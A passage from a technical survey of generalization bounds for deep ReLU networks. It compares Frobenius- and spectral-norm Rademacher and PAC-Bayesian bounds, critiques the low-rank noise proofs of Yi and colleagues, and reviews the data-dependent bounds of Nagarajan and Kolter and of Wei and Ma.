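$$\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^d\;\mathbb E\exp\big(\lambda P_F\,\lVert\textstyle\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\rVert\big)\Big),\qquad P_F=\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_F .$$

The factors of 2 are now inside the logarithm, where they add up to $d\ln2$ instead of multiplying. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the Rademacher complexity is at most

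$$\frac{B\,P_F\,(\sqrt{2d\ln2}+1)}{\sqrt m}.$$

This bound has no factor $h$ and only a weak explicit dependence on depth, but the product of Frobenius norms grows much faster with depth than the product of spectral norms. The table compares the bound with the PAC-Bayesian term for ten layers of 1,000 units with spectral norm 1, 50,000 examples and $B/\gamma=1$. Both columns omit constants, and the PAC-Bayesian column also omits the logarithm.

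| Stable rank of every layer | PAC-Bayesian term | Golowich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 45 | $1.4\times10^8$ |

The two are equal at a stable rank of about 3.6. Golowich and colleagues' bound can therefore be far below 1, but only if nearly every layer is close to rank one.

Golowich and colleagues argue that the remaining $\sqrt d$ must also disappear in some cases. A network with one unit in every layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit whose weight vector has length $M$, the product of the layers' norms, so its sample complexity depends on $M$ but cannot depend on $d$. The PAC-Bayesian bound still includes a factor of $d^{3/2}$ for this network, which is 1,000 for a hundred layers.

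Their second theorem removes the bound's dependence on depth altogether. If the product of Frobenius norms is at most ten times the product of spectral norms, then the product of the stable ranks is at most 100. In a network with a hundred layers, at least one stable rank must then be below 1.05. We can replace that layer by a rank-one matrix with little effect on the output. A rank-one layer passes on a single number, so the layers after it compute a function of one variable, which adds little complexity. The bound then depends on the shallower network in front of that layer.

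In exchange, the bound shrinks more slowly, as $m^{-1/4}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$. Ignoring logarithms, it is smaller than the bound with $\sqrt d$ only when $d$ exceeds $\sqrt m$, or about 224 layers for 50,000 examples. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the first theorem so that the explicit dependence on depth often disappears. But these results still contain the product of Frobenius norms, which is $2^d$ if every layer has a norm of 2. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping this product constant is "quite restrictive in practice".

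### Size of the output or complexity of the class?

In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) object that lower bounds of this kind mostly measure how large a network's outputs can be. Their example is a lower bound by Taheri, Xie and Lederer for networks with a limit on the sum of absolute weights. Its proof uses a network of width one with a one-dimensional input. They criticize the lower bounds from Bartlett and colleagues and from the 2015 paper for the same reason. In their view, none of these results covers the case where the spectral norms are near 1 or the loss is bounded.

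In the width-one example, a network of any depth computes a multiple of $\max(0,x)$ or $\max(0,-x)$. If the product of the norms can reach a million, the Rademacher complexity is a million times larger than for a product of 1. But these networks cannot label even two points in all four possible ways with a positive margin. Classification error is also never more than 1, however large the scores are, so learning with a bounded loss takes few examples here. The lower bound is correct for Rademacher complexity but implies almost nothing about classification.

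This criticism applies fully to Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the network's outputs before any loss is applied. The second half also applies to the 2015 construction, which needs a large product of norms. I would not extend the first half to that construction, because shattering 65,536 points is a real obstacle for a bounded loss as well.

Two results for networks with one hidden layer cover spectral norms near 1. Vardi and colleagues count shattered points because a lower bound on Rademacher complexity need not carry over to bounded losses. In their example above, both spectral norms equal 1 and the networks still shatter 4,000 points.

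The other result is in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019). It applies to inputs of length up to $\sqrt h$ and weight matrices with spectral norms of at most a constant and Frobenius norms of at most $R$. For networks of constant depth and a bounded loss, Daniely and Granot prove that about $hR^2$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and spectral norms of at most 1 can shatter nearly $hR^2$ points. Earlier bounds, including the PAC-Bayesian one, required $h^2R^2$ examples. With $h=1{,}000$ and $R=10$, each layer has a million weights, and the requirement falls from 100 million examples to 100,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

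The remaining factor $h$ in $hR^2$ is the squared length of the inputs, so Daniely and Granot have removed the PAC-Bayesian bound's explicit width factor. Their proof works by counting the bits needed to describe a random approximation of the network that is correct on average. Passing this approximation through an activation function requires a Taylor series, so the upper bound applies to smooth activations but not to the ReLU.

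Nong and Ledent's objection is therefore strongest for deep networks. When all spectral norms are near 1 and the loss is bounded, none of these lower bounds implies that the number of examples needed must grow with depth as the PAC-Bayesian bound does. Vardi and colleagues call the extension to deeper networks their most tantalizing open question, and conjecture that the existing upper bounds are all relatively loose.

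### Where each factor comes from

The table assigns each factor under the square root to the inequality, the proof method or the class of networks.

| Factor | Source of the loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln(dh)$ | matrix inequality | the Davidson–Szarek inequality removes it for dense layers |
| $h$ | proof method | Daniely and Granot avoid it at constant depth |
| $d^2$ | proof method, at least in part | networks of width one have no cost for depth |
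| $\sum r_i$ | class of networks, for one hidden layer; open for deep ones | Vardi and colleagues' lower bound |
| $\prod\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2$ | class of networks, when the product is large | the 2015 construction, though with a smaller exponent |

If a bound contained only the last two factors, its complexity term for the example network would be about 0.14, ignoring constants. None of the bounds above has this form for deep networks.

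Even such a theorem would not help with a network like the trained ResNet50, whose product of spectral norms was already about $10^{27}$ before training. A useful bound for such a network has to cover a smaller class than all networks with the same spectral norms. One option is to measure the weights from their initial values. Daniely and Granot note that a randomly initialized layer has a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt h$, which makes their bound no better than one based on the number of weights, but that the distance a layer moves during training is often much smaller. Their theorem also holds with this distance in place of the Frobenius norm, as long as the initial matrices and the changes both have spectral norms of at most a constant.

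## Can the noise be controlled without its spectral norm?

Yi and colleagues propose a way to satisfy the margin lemma without limiting the spectral norms of the noise matrices. They bound the change in the scores by the length of a single random vector and let the noise be larger in some directions of weight space than in others. This removes the factor $\ln(dh)$. One version also replaces the width with the number of classes, but its proof has two gaps.

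### One vector instead of $d$ matrices

Yi and colleagues treat the noise in the whole network as one vector $u$ with $N$ entries, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2R$. $R$ contains the relative variance of each weight's noise and the correlations between weights, and $R=I$ gives the isotropic noise of the original proof. They look for a sensitivity matrix $A$ such that, for every input of length at most $B$, no class score changes by more than $\lVert Au\rVert_2$. If $\lVert Au\rVert_2$ is below $\gamma/4$ with probability at least 1/2, the margin lemma applies.

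The squared length $\lVert Au\rVert_2^2$ has mean $\sigma^2\operatorname{Tr}(ARA^\top)$. An inequality by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang shows that, with probability at least 1/2, the squared length is at most

$$\kappa=1+2\ln2+\sqrt{4\ln2}\approx4.05$$

times its mean. Since the margin lemma only asks for probability 1/2, Markov's inequality would give an even smaller factor of 2. The noise level can therefore be as large as

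$$\sigma^2=\frac{\gamma^2}{16\,\kappa\operatorname{Tr}(ARA^\top)} .$$

This formula contains no logarithm. In the original proof, the logarithm comes from the dimensional factor $2h$ and the union bound over layers. Here the contributions of all directions and layers add up to one number, and its mean is enough to control it. But the proof still has to cover the worst input, which it now does through $A$.

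### The shape of the noise

The prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2I$, so the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\operatorname{Tr}R-\ln\det R-N\right),$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. After inserting the formula for $\sigma^2$, Yi and colleagues minimize over $R$. Using $\kappa$ instead of the exact tail bound makes the divergence slightly larger but gives a closed-form solution:

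$$R^*=\big(I+\eta^2A^\top A\big)^{-1},\qquad\eta^2=\frac{16\,\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

In a direction that $A$ stretches by a factor $a$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2/(1+\eta^2a^2)$. If $\eta a=3$, for example, the variance is a tenth of the prior's. In directions that do not affect the scores, the variance remains $\sigma^2$.

This optimization does not improve the paper's theorems. The prior cannot depend on the trained weights, so the proofs replace $\operatorname{Tr}(ARA^\top)$ with an estimate of the larger quantity $\operatorname{Tr}(AA^\top)$. They therefore choose $\sigma$ as if $R$ were the identity. The last three terms of the divergence cancel when $R=I$ but add a positive amount when $R=R^*$. Isotropic noise would thus give the same theorems with slightly smaller constants, so any improvement over the original bound must come from $A$.

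We can avoid this loss, because $\sigma$ is a single number and we can fix a list of values for it before training, as Neyshabur and colleagues do for $\beta$. If $\sigma$ matches $R^*$, the divergence simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\sum_j\ln\big(1+\eta^2a_j^2\big),$$

where the $a_j$ are the singular values of $A$. The size of the noise now appears only inside a logarithm, but every sensitive direction adds a term to the sum. If all $N$ directions are sensitive, the formula essentially counts parameters.

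The same idea works with the original spectral-norm estimate if we give the prior a larger variance than the noise. For the ten-layer example, this reduces the complexity term, including all constants, from about 17,000 to about 140, far below the 7,500 that an exact concentration inequality gives. However, the new bound depends on the number of weights, a dependence that norm-based bounds were meant to avoid.

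### The diagonal choice

The simplest sensitivity matrix treats all weights in a layer alike. For layer $l$ it is

$$A_l=e\sqrt d\,B\prod_{i\ne l}\lVert W_i\rVert_2\;I .$$

The table shows how this choice and the low-rank one change the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues. The last column is for the network with ten layers of 1,000 units, now with $K=10$ classes, and again leaves out constants.

| Noise control | Factor in the bound | Value | Complexity term |
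|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm, with Tropp's inequality | $h\ln(dh)$ | 9,200 | 136 |
| Diagonal sensitivity matrix | $h^2$ | 1,000,000 | 1,414 |
| Low-rank sensitivity matrix | $K$ | 10 | 4.5 |

The diagonal choice is valid for every input because it follows from the perturbation lemma. But $\lVert Au\rVert_2$ contains the Frobenius norm of each noise matrix, where the lemma has the spectral norm. For dense noise and $h=1{,}000$, the Frobenius norm is about $\sigma h=1{,}000\sigma$, while the spectral norm is about $2\sigma\sqrt h=63\sigma$ and Tropp's estimate, which includes the logarithm, is $146\sigma$. Avoiding the logarithm this way therefore gives a much looser bound than keeping it.

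Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal bound is looser for wide networks, but describe it as tighter for deep ones because it has $d^2$ where the original has $d^2\ln d$. However, its factor of $h^2$ is smaller than the original's $h\ln(dh)$ only if the depth $d$ exceeds $e^h/h$, which is more than 2,200 layers even at a width $h$ of 10.

Rescaling gives all layers the same spectral norm and therefore the same sensitivity, so the optimized noise is also isotropic here, with $R^*$ a multiple of the identity.

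### The low-rank choice

At a given input $x$, a small change to the weights of layer $l$ affects the network's $K$ class scores only through at most $K$ directions in weight space. The Jacobian $J_l(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to those weights, determines these directions. It has $K$ rows and up to $h^2$ columns.

Yi and colleagues build $A_l$ from these $K$ directions, giving each the sensitivity $\sqrt d\,B\prod_{i\ne l}\lVert W_i\rVert_2$ and all other directions zero. The trace is then a sum over $K$ directions instead of $h^2$, so the theorem has $K$ in place of $h\ln(dh)$.

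For the example network, the complexity term without constants is about 4.5, and reducing it to 1 would take a million training examples instead of 920 million. With all constants, the term is about 300, so the bound would still be vacuous, but it would greatly improve on every spectral-norm version of the proof.

### Two gaps in the low-rank proof

The proof begins with a first-order expansion,

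$$f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)=\sum_{l=1}^dJ_l(x)u_l+\text{remainder},$$

and then drops the remainder without bounding it. For example, suppose a network has two layers with one unit each, both weights are 1, and the noise adds 0.1 to each. For the input $B$, the output rises from $B$ to $1.21B$, a change of $0.21B$. The low-rank formula gives $\lVert Au\rVert_2=0.20B$, which is too small.

ReLUs can make the remainder more important. If a unit's input is slightly negative, the unit is off, and the derivative with respect to its incoming weights is zero. Noise can switch it on and change the output in a way the first-order term omits. The perturbation lemma covers all of these effects, but its bound includes a factor of $e$ and requires the noise in each layer to stay below a limit.

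The other gap is that the directions in $A_l$ come from the Jacobian at one input, but the margin lemma requires the scores to stay close for all inputs at once. Yi and colleagues replace the input's length with its maximum, $B$, which accounts for differences in the inputs' length but not in their direction.

In a single linear layer with $h$ inputs and $K$ outputs, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight moves the output by about $\sigma B\sqrt K$ for a fixed input and about $\sigma B(\sqrt h+\sqrt K)$ for the worst input. With $h=1{,}000$ and $K=10$, these are $3.2\sigma B$ and $34.8\sigma B$.

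No other choice of $A$ solves the problem for this layer. If we change one weight by 1, some input of length $B$ has a score that changes by $B$. Every column of $A$ must therefore have length at least $B$, and since there are $Kh$ weights,

$$\operatorname{Tr}(A^\top A)\ge KhB^2 .$$

The diagonal matrix $A=B\,I$ attains this minimum. In units of $\sigma^2B^2$, the squared change in the output is about 10 for a fixed input and about 1,210 for the worst input. The smallest valid sensitivity matrix gives a bound of 10,000, so the spectral norm gives a tighter bound for this layer when the proof has to cover every input.

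### A consistency check

We can also see that the low-rank inequality is false in general by combining it with noise that matches $R^*$. Only $dK$ directions are then sensitive, so the divergence would be

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{dK}2\ln\left(1+\frac{\eta^2d\,B^2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2}\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\right),$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the common spectral norm of the rescaled layers. For the example network this is about 670, which gives a complexity term of 0.47 with all constants included. The bound would no longer be vacuous. But in the directions that the formula treats as harmless, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 3, while a typical weight has size 0.01.

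Random labels show that such a bound cannot hold. For a three-layer network with ten classes and 50,000 examples, the complexity term would stay below 0.9 even if $B^2\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert W\rVert_2^4/\gamma^2$ were $10^{60}$. But a wide enough three-layer network can fit 50,000 random labels exactly, and its error on fresh random labels is 0.9. So the low-rank inequality cannot hold for every input and every noise vector.

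This does not refute the theorem itself. Yi and colleagues use much less noise than in this check, about 0.0015 per weight for the example network, and at that level the scores might move little enough. Their proof does not show that they do. For one hidden layer and a single output, the Frobenius-norm result of Vardi, Shamir and Srebro already gives a bound without a width factor. For deeper networks, the low-rank theorem needs two additional assumptions:

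- The same $K$ directions in each layer contain the Jacobians of all inputs that matter.
- The remainder is small compared with the first-order change, including the effect of units that the noise switches on or off.

Yi and colleagues also interpret the theorem as showing that sharpness harms generalization only in directions that affect the output. This interpretation fits the calculation at one input, but a direction that doesn't affect the output for one image may affect it for another.

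### Convolutional layers

For convolutions that wrap around at the edges, Yi and colleagues add the noise to the filter and analyze the network in the frequency domain, where the circulant weight matrices are diagonal. A network without ReLUs would therefore process each frequency separately. They approximate the network with ReLUs as a chain of diagonal matrices with ReLUs in between.

However, a ReLU does not act on frequencies separately. For example, the two-position signal $(1,-1)$ has normalized Fourier transform $(0,\sqrt2)$. The ReLU changes the signal to $(1,0)$, whose transform is about $(0.71,0.71)$, creating a component at frequency zero. Applying the ReLU to the transform instead would leave $(0,\sqrt2)$ unchanged. Most signals have complex Fourier coefficients, for which the ReLU is not defined. The proof does not bound the error of its approximation.

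The circulant theorem also assumes that noise affects the scores only through the first $K$ frequencies. A single score can depend on every frequency in the input, so even a network without ReLUs may not satisfy this assumption.

The theorem also has a normalization error. It measures a layer's spectral norm by the largest entry of the filter's normalized Fourier transform, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt h$. For example, a filter that leaves its input unchanged has spectral norm 1, but this formula gives 0.03 for $h=1{,}000$. Using the unnormalized transform corrects the error.

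The theorem for convolutions without wraparound has a sounder basis because it uses the perturbation lemma, so it needs neither a first-order expansion nor a frequency-domain ReLU. Its sensitivity matrix includes a matrix $P$ that copies the $k$ filter weights to their places in the full weight matrix, and a Toeplitz matrix $T$ that may weight some noise patterns more heavily than others. With $T=I$, the main factor in the bound is supposed to be $k$.

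But each weight appears about $h$ times in $P$, so $P$ contains about $kh$ ones. The trace counts all of them, so the factor is about $kh$. Other choices of $T$ do not help, because the theorem multiplies the bound by the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest frequency response of $T$. This ratio is 1 for the identity and larger for any $T$ with an uneven response.

For short filters, the triangle-inequality estimate of the noise norm leads to a better sensitivity matrix:

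$$\lVert U_l\rVert_2\le\sum_{j=1}^k|u_{l,j}|\le\sqrt k\,\lVert u_l\rVert_2 .$$

We can therefore use the diagonal choice on the filter weights with an additional factor of $\sqrt k$, which gives $k^2$ in the bound. For a $3\times3$ filter on an image with 1,024 positions, the factor is 9 in the theorem, about 9,200 with the corrected trace, and 81 with the triangle inequality. The factor of 81 holds for every input, with or without wraparound.

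### Residual networks

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input:

$$f^l(x)=W_l\,\phi\big(f^{l-1}(x)\big)+f^{l-1}(x).$$

Such a layer can stretch a difference between two signals by a factor of up to $\lVert W_l\rVert_2+1$. For the perturbation bound, Yi and colleagues cite Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, whose own proof uses isotropic noise and Tropp's inequality. The diagonal sensitivity matrix then leads to the complexity measure

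$$\prod_{l=1}^d\big(\lVert W_l\rVert_2+1\big)^2\sum_{l=1}^d\frac{\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2}{(\lVert W_l\rVert_2+1)^2}.$$

Yi and colleagues' formula does not support their conclusion that the noise spreads additively along the residual connections, "preventing exponential amplification across depth". If every $W_l$ has spectral norm 1, the product of the stretching factors is $2^d$, or 1,024 for ten layers, compared with 1 for an ordinary network with the same norms. With ten layers, the residual bound's complexity term is 512 times as large as that of the diagonal bound for the ordinary network.

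This growth can actually occur. If every $W_l$ is the identity and the input has only positive entries, each layer doubles its input, so ten layers multiply it by 1,024. Residual connections prevent exponential growth only when the added parts are small. For example, if $\lVert W_l\rVert_2\le1/d$, the product stays below $e$.

The proof also assumes that all layers have the same spectral norm. We can't arrange this by rescaling the layers of a residual network, because rescaling can change the function. Consider two layers with one unit each, a positive input and both weights equal to 1. The network multiplies its input by $(1+1)(1+1)=4$. If we double one weight and halve the other, the factor becomes $3\times1.5=4.5$. Using a list of values for $\sigma$ instead of $\beta$ fixes this step and adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

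Every version of the framework still has a product over layers, because each $A_l$ includes the worst-case stretching of all the other layers. In the ten-layer example, replacing $h\ln(dh)$ with $K$ would divide the complexity term by about 30, but raising every layer's spectral norm from 1 to 1.5 would multiply it by 58.

### Earlier work with correlated noise

PAC-Bayes proofs used unequal and correlated noise before 2026. *Weight Expansion* (2022), which studies dropout, notes that Alquier and colleagues optimized a bound over Gaussian posteriors with a full covariance matrix in 2016.

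*How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses correlations between the trained weights to set the correlations in the posterior. The KL term grows with these correlations, and the paper proposes a training penalty that keeps them low.

Correlated noise can greatly increase the divergence. If all weights keep the prior's variance, correlation adds $-\frac12\ln\det R$, which is never negative. In a layer of 1,000 units, a noise correlation of 0.1 between corresponding incoming weights of every pair of units adds about 50,000 to the divergence, when even 3,100 is too much for a useful bound with 50,000 examples. Correlated noise can only help if it allows a much larger $\sigma$ or reflects correlations that are already in the prior.

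*Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022) applies correlated noise to adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. It uses separate correlation matrices for clean and altered data. Its successor, *S2O* (2026), combines the PAC-Bayes theorem with a perturbation bound and a bound on the random noise, and the result depends on the norms of the correlation matrices. Yi and colleagues note that this approach requires a spectral-norm inequality for correlated matrices, and that using a sensitivity matrix avoids this requirement.

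*De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) adapts the noise to the curvature of the loss instead. It sets the noise variance for each weight from the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The bound has one term for effective curvature and another for the distance of the weights from their starting point, and the prior's variance sets the trade-off between them. The paper uses the Hessian's diagonal rather than its eigenvalues because the bound then stays the same when the weights are rescaled, and because the diagonal is much easier to compute.

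### Extensions to graph networks

Two later papers extend the low-rank argument to graph networks. *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* calls spectral-norm concentration "brittle" for deep, wide or structured networks. It replaces $h\ln(dh)$ with $K$ times a factor that depends on how signals spread through the graph. With the standard normalization, this factor is 1 if every node has the same number of neighbours and can be smaller for irregular graphs. The proof again drops the remainder of a first-order expansion. The paper acknowledges that treating the noise in different layers as independent may loosen the bounds.

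*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to graphs that an attacker has altered. If the attacker can change each node's features by a vector of length up to $\epsilon$, the bound contains $B+\epsilon$ instead of $B$. The paper states the first-order expansion as an exact equality for any perturbation, which is false for networks with more than one trainable layer, as the two-unit example shows.

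They also remove a term from earlier bounds that grows as the smallest spectral norm in the network shrinks. If one weight matrix has spectral norm 0.01, the earlier version of $\beta$ is at least 100, however small the other matrices' norms are. Their version of $\beta$ depends only on the largest norms. But without a bound on the remainder, their proof does not show that noise of the chosen size is safe for a layer with such a small norm.

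## Can measured activations and Jacobians replace the product of norms?

The product of spectral norms limits how much a network can stretch any difference between inputs, but trained networks usually stretch real images far less. Several bounds therefore replace the product with quantities measured on the training data, mainly the lengths of hidden activations and the norms of Jacobians, but they also add other factors. In the most detailed comparison on trained networks, the new bound was larger than the older ones except at depth 28.

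### Why measuring is not enough

Let $s_i(x)$ be the length of the signal after layer $i$ for an input $x$, with $s_0(x)=\lVert x\rVert$. A unit's pre-activation is its value before the ReLU. Let $J_{j\leftarrow i}(x)$ be the Jacobian that contains the derivatives of layer $j$'s pre-activations with respect to layer $i$'s. If noise $U_i$ in layer $i$ switches no unit on or off, it changes the vector of scores by at most

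$$\lVert J_{d\leftarrow i}(x)\rVert_2\;\lVert U_i\rVert_2\;s_{i-1}(x).$$

The perturbation lemma has the same structure, but it replaces $s_{i-1}(x)$ with $B$ times the product of the norms of all earlier layers, and the Jacobian with the product of the norms of all later layers.

We cannot put the measured values directly into the theorem. Training fits the weights to the training examples, so the Jacobians could be small on those examples and large elsewhere, just as training error can be zero when the true error is high. To prove a bound, we must also show that the measured limits hold for most new inputs.

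### Noise at a single input

*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for ReLU networks, starting from a weaker condition on the noise. The margin lemma needs noise that, with probability 1/2, leaves the scores nearly unchanged on all inputs at once. Nagarajan and Kolter require this only for each input separately, with probability at least $1-1/\sqrt m$, so the harmful noise can differ between inputs. The stricter probability adds only a logarithmic factor. A proof of this kind could use the low-rank argument of Yi and colleagues more safely, since their Jacobian also describes one input at a time.

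Multiplying the Gaussian noise matrix $U_i$ by a fixed vector of length $s$ gives independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\sigma s$. At a fixed input $x$, noise in layer $i$ therefore changes a later unit's pre-activation by a normal number whose standard deviation is $\sigma s_{i-1}(x)$ times the length of that unit's row in the Jacobian, with no explicit dependence on width.

For example, take ten layers of 1,000 units in which all signals and Jacobian rows have length 1. With 50,000 training examples, the tail bound based on these lengths limits the change in a score to about $62\sigma$, before the proof's safety margins. The perturbation lemma gives a limit of about $1{,}700\sigma$, even with the exact noise norm and a spectral norm of 1 in every layer.

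### One condition at a time

This calculation assumes that the noise does not switch any units on or off and that the signals and Jacobians have limited size. Nagarajan and Kolter impose these conditions on the training data and prove that a looser version of them holds for most new inputs.

| Property of a layer | Limit on all training examples | Limit on most new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobians from earlier layers | at most $\psi$ | at most $2\psi$ |
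| Length of each row of these Jacobians | at most $\zeta$ | at most $2\zeta$ |
| Length of the signal | at most $\alpha$ | at most $2\alpha$ |
| Absolute value of every pre-activation | at least $\theta$ | at least $\theta/2$ |

Each layer and each Jacobian has its own limits. The proof goes through the properties in order, starting with the first layer:

1. Take an input at which all earlier properties satisfy their looser limits. With high probability, the noise switches no earlier unit and changes the next property by less than half the distance between its two limits.
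2. The proof can now treat this property as the margin lemma treats a margin. If the trained network violates the looser limit at a new input, the noisy network usually violates a limit halfway between the two. On the training examples, the noisy network rarely does so. The PAC-Bayes theorem carries this over to new inputs.
3. The share of new inputs that violate at least one limit therefore grows by at most about $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/m}$.
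4. After the last hidden layer, the same argument applies to the classification margin.

Because the failure rates of all the steps add up, the final bound has an extra factor of $d$:

$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,\lVert w-w_0\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt m}\right).$$

Here $w_0$ is the random initialization and $\sigma$ is the largest noise level at which every step works. Choosing the limits after training also requires a grid over up to $4d^2$ constants, which adds another term that grows with depth.

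A ten-layer network needs nearly 40 of the repeated steps. With 50,000 examples, $\delta=0.01$ and the constants in the proof, the error terms from these steps add up to nearly 2 even if the KL divergence is zero. The theorem is therefore vacuous at this size for any weights.

The dependence on width also returns. Up to logarithmic factors, $1/\sigma$ is $\sqrt h$ times the largest of five terms, one for each property in the table and one for the margin. The terms for the margin and the pre-activations contain a factor of $1/\sqrt h$ that cancels the $\sqrt h$, but the Jacobian terms have no such factor. In experiments at depths 8 and 14, the term for Jacobian rows did not change with width, so its contribution to $1/\sigma$ grows like $\sqrt h$.

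The proof still uses Tropp's inequality to bound the spectral norm of $U_i$, because noise also changes the Jacobians and this norm limits the change. For ten layers of 1,000 units, the inequality gives a bound of $195\sigma$ at the required failure probability. The Davidson–Szarek inequality would give $68\sigma$, but this would improve only one of the five terms, and the pre-activation term is usually the largest.

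### The smallest pre-activation

Nagarajan and Kolter measured the terms for signal lengths, Jacobian rows and the margin on networks trained on 4,096 MNIST images until 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. With 1,280 units per layer, these terms were typically between 1 and 100, while the corresponding product-of-norms term from Neyshabur and colleagues reached about $10^5$ at depth 10. In an 11-layer network of this width, the signal after the tenth layer was at least 100 times shorter than the upper limit given by the product of norms.

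With 40 units per layer, these measured terms grew exponentially with depth, as $1.57^d$, even though the formula they appear in contains no product over layers. The product-based term grew as $2.15^d$. Adding ten layers multiplies the measured terms by about 90 and the product-based term by about 2,100.

The pre-activation term cancels this advantage. It contains $1/\theta$, so a single unit that is close to zero on a single training image can make the whole bound enormous. At width 1,280, the smallest pre-activation rounded to zero and the term was undefined. At width 40, Nagarajan and Kolter also calculated what would happen if they could ignore the worst cases:

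| Pre-activations included | Size of the term at width 40 |
|---|---|
| All | orders of magnitude above $10^4$ |
| All but the 5% of training images with the smallest values | about $10^4$ |
| The larger half in each layer, for each image | about $10^2$ |

Only the first row belongs to a valid bound. At moderate depths, that bound was orders of magnitude larger than those of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, but with 28 layers of 40 units it was smaller than both. These comparisons leave out the sample size and a logarithm, so they rank the bounds but don't give a guaranteed error rate.

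Small pre-activations are hard to avoid. A network with seven hidden layers of 40 units has more than 1.1 million pre-activations on 4,096 images. If these were independent standard normal numbers, the smallest absolute value would be about one millionth, and doubling the number of images would halve it. The term would then grow in proportion to $m$, and the bound would grow like $\sqrt m$ despite the $\sqrt m$ in its denominator.

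The condition is also stricter than necessary. A unit whose preactivation is close to zero outputs almost nothing whether it is on or off, so switching it hardly changes the scores. Nagarajan and Kolter regard the condition as a limitation of their analysis of ReLU networks and suggest letting a small share of units switch. Earlier work made that weaker assumption, but its guarantees applied to randomized or compressed networks.

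### Putting the conditions into the loss

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, prove all the conditions at once by changing the loss function. Let $\ell$ be a loss between 0 and 1. For each measured property, they choose a limit and define a factor that is 1 up to the limit, falls in a straight line to 0 at twice the limit, and stays at 0 beyond that. The augmented loss is

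$$\tilde\ell=1+(\ell-1)\times\text{(product of all the factors)}.$$

If a signal has length 7 and its limit is 5, the factor is 0.6, which raises an original loss of 0.2 to $1-0.8\times0.6=0.52$. If the length is 10 or more, the augmented loss is 1.

The augmented loss is never smaller than the original loss, and the two are equal on the training data if every training example satisfies the limits. A generalization bound for the augmented loss therefore also bounds the original loss on new data, and the proof doesn't need to show separately that each condition holds there.

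The difficulty is that the factors also depend on the hidden layers. A covering-number proof needs the augmented loss to change slowly when any layer changes. Limiting only the Jacobians from each layer to the output is not enough, because a change in one layer also changes the Jacobians of later layers. Wei and Ma therefore limit the Jacobians between every pair of layers. If $A$ and $B$ are the Jacobians of two successive parts of the network, and $A'$ and $B'$ are their values after a change, then

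$$A'B'-AB=(A'-A)B'+A(B'-B).$$

Each change now multiplies a Jacobian that is already bounded, so the effects add up over the layers. Since the proof counts matrix multiplications and activations as separate layers, it must bound 190 Jacobians for a ten-layer network.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function so that the Jacobians don't jump when a signal changes slightly. For ReLU networks, Wei and Ma sketch a version that again depends on the smallest pre-activation.

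In the simplified theorem, $T$ is the largest length of any input or hidden signal on the training data, and $J$ is the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between layers. Both must be at least 1. If the network classifies all training examples with margin at least $\gamma$, its true error is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\big(\frac J\gamma+d^3J^2\big)\,T\,S_{2,1}+d^2J\,S_{1,1}}{\sqrt m}+d\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}m}\right),$$

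where $S_{2,1}=(1+\sum_i\lVert W_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3})^{3/2}$ and $S_{1,1}$ has the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $W_i$ in place of the (2,1) norm.

For shallow networks, the factor $d^3$ makes this bound worse than the older ones. Suppose a network has dense layers of 1,000 units, every layer has spectral norm 2, and $T=\gamma=B=1$. The smallest possible value of $J$ is then 2, because the Jacobian of a single linear layer is its weight matrix. Apart from logarithms, constants and a common factor of $S_{2,1}$, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is 512 for ten layers and this one is about 9,000. For 28 layers, their bound is about 134 million and this one is about 127,000. Wei and Ma's full theorem uses the separate Jacobian norms instead of their maximum, so it can be tighter.

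They also measured the bound's leading term on a 16-layer WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they multiplied the signal length at each of three blocks by the norm of the Jacobian from that block to the output, added the three products and divided by the margin. The largest values were much higher when they trained without batch normalization. Penalizing the Jacobians during training also improved test performance. This is evidence that the measured quantities matter in practice, although the leading term alone doesn't give a guaranteed error rate.

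### Convolutions and many classes

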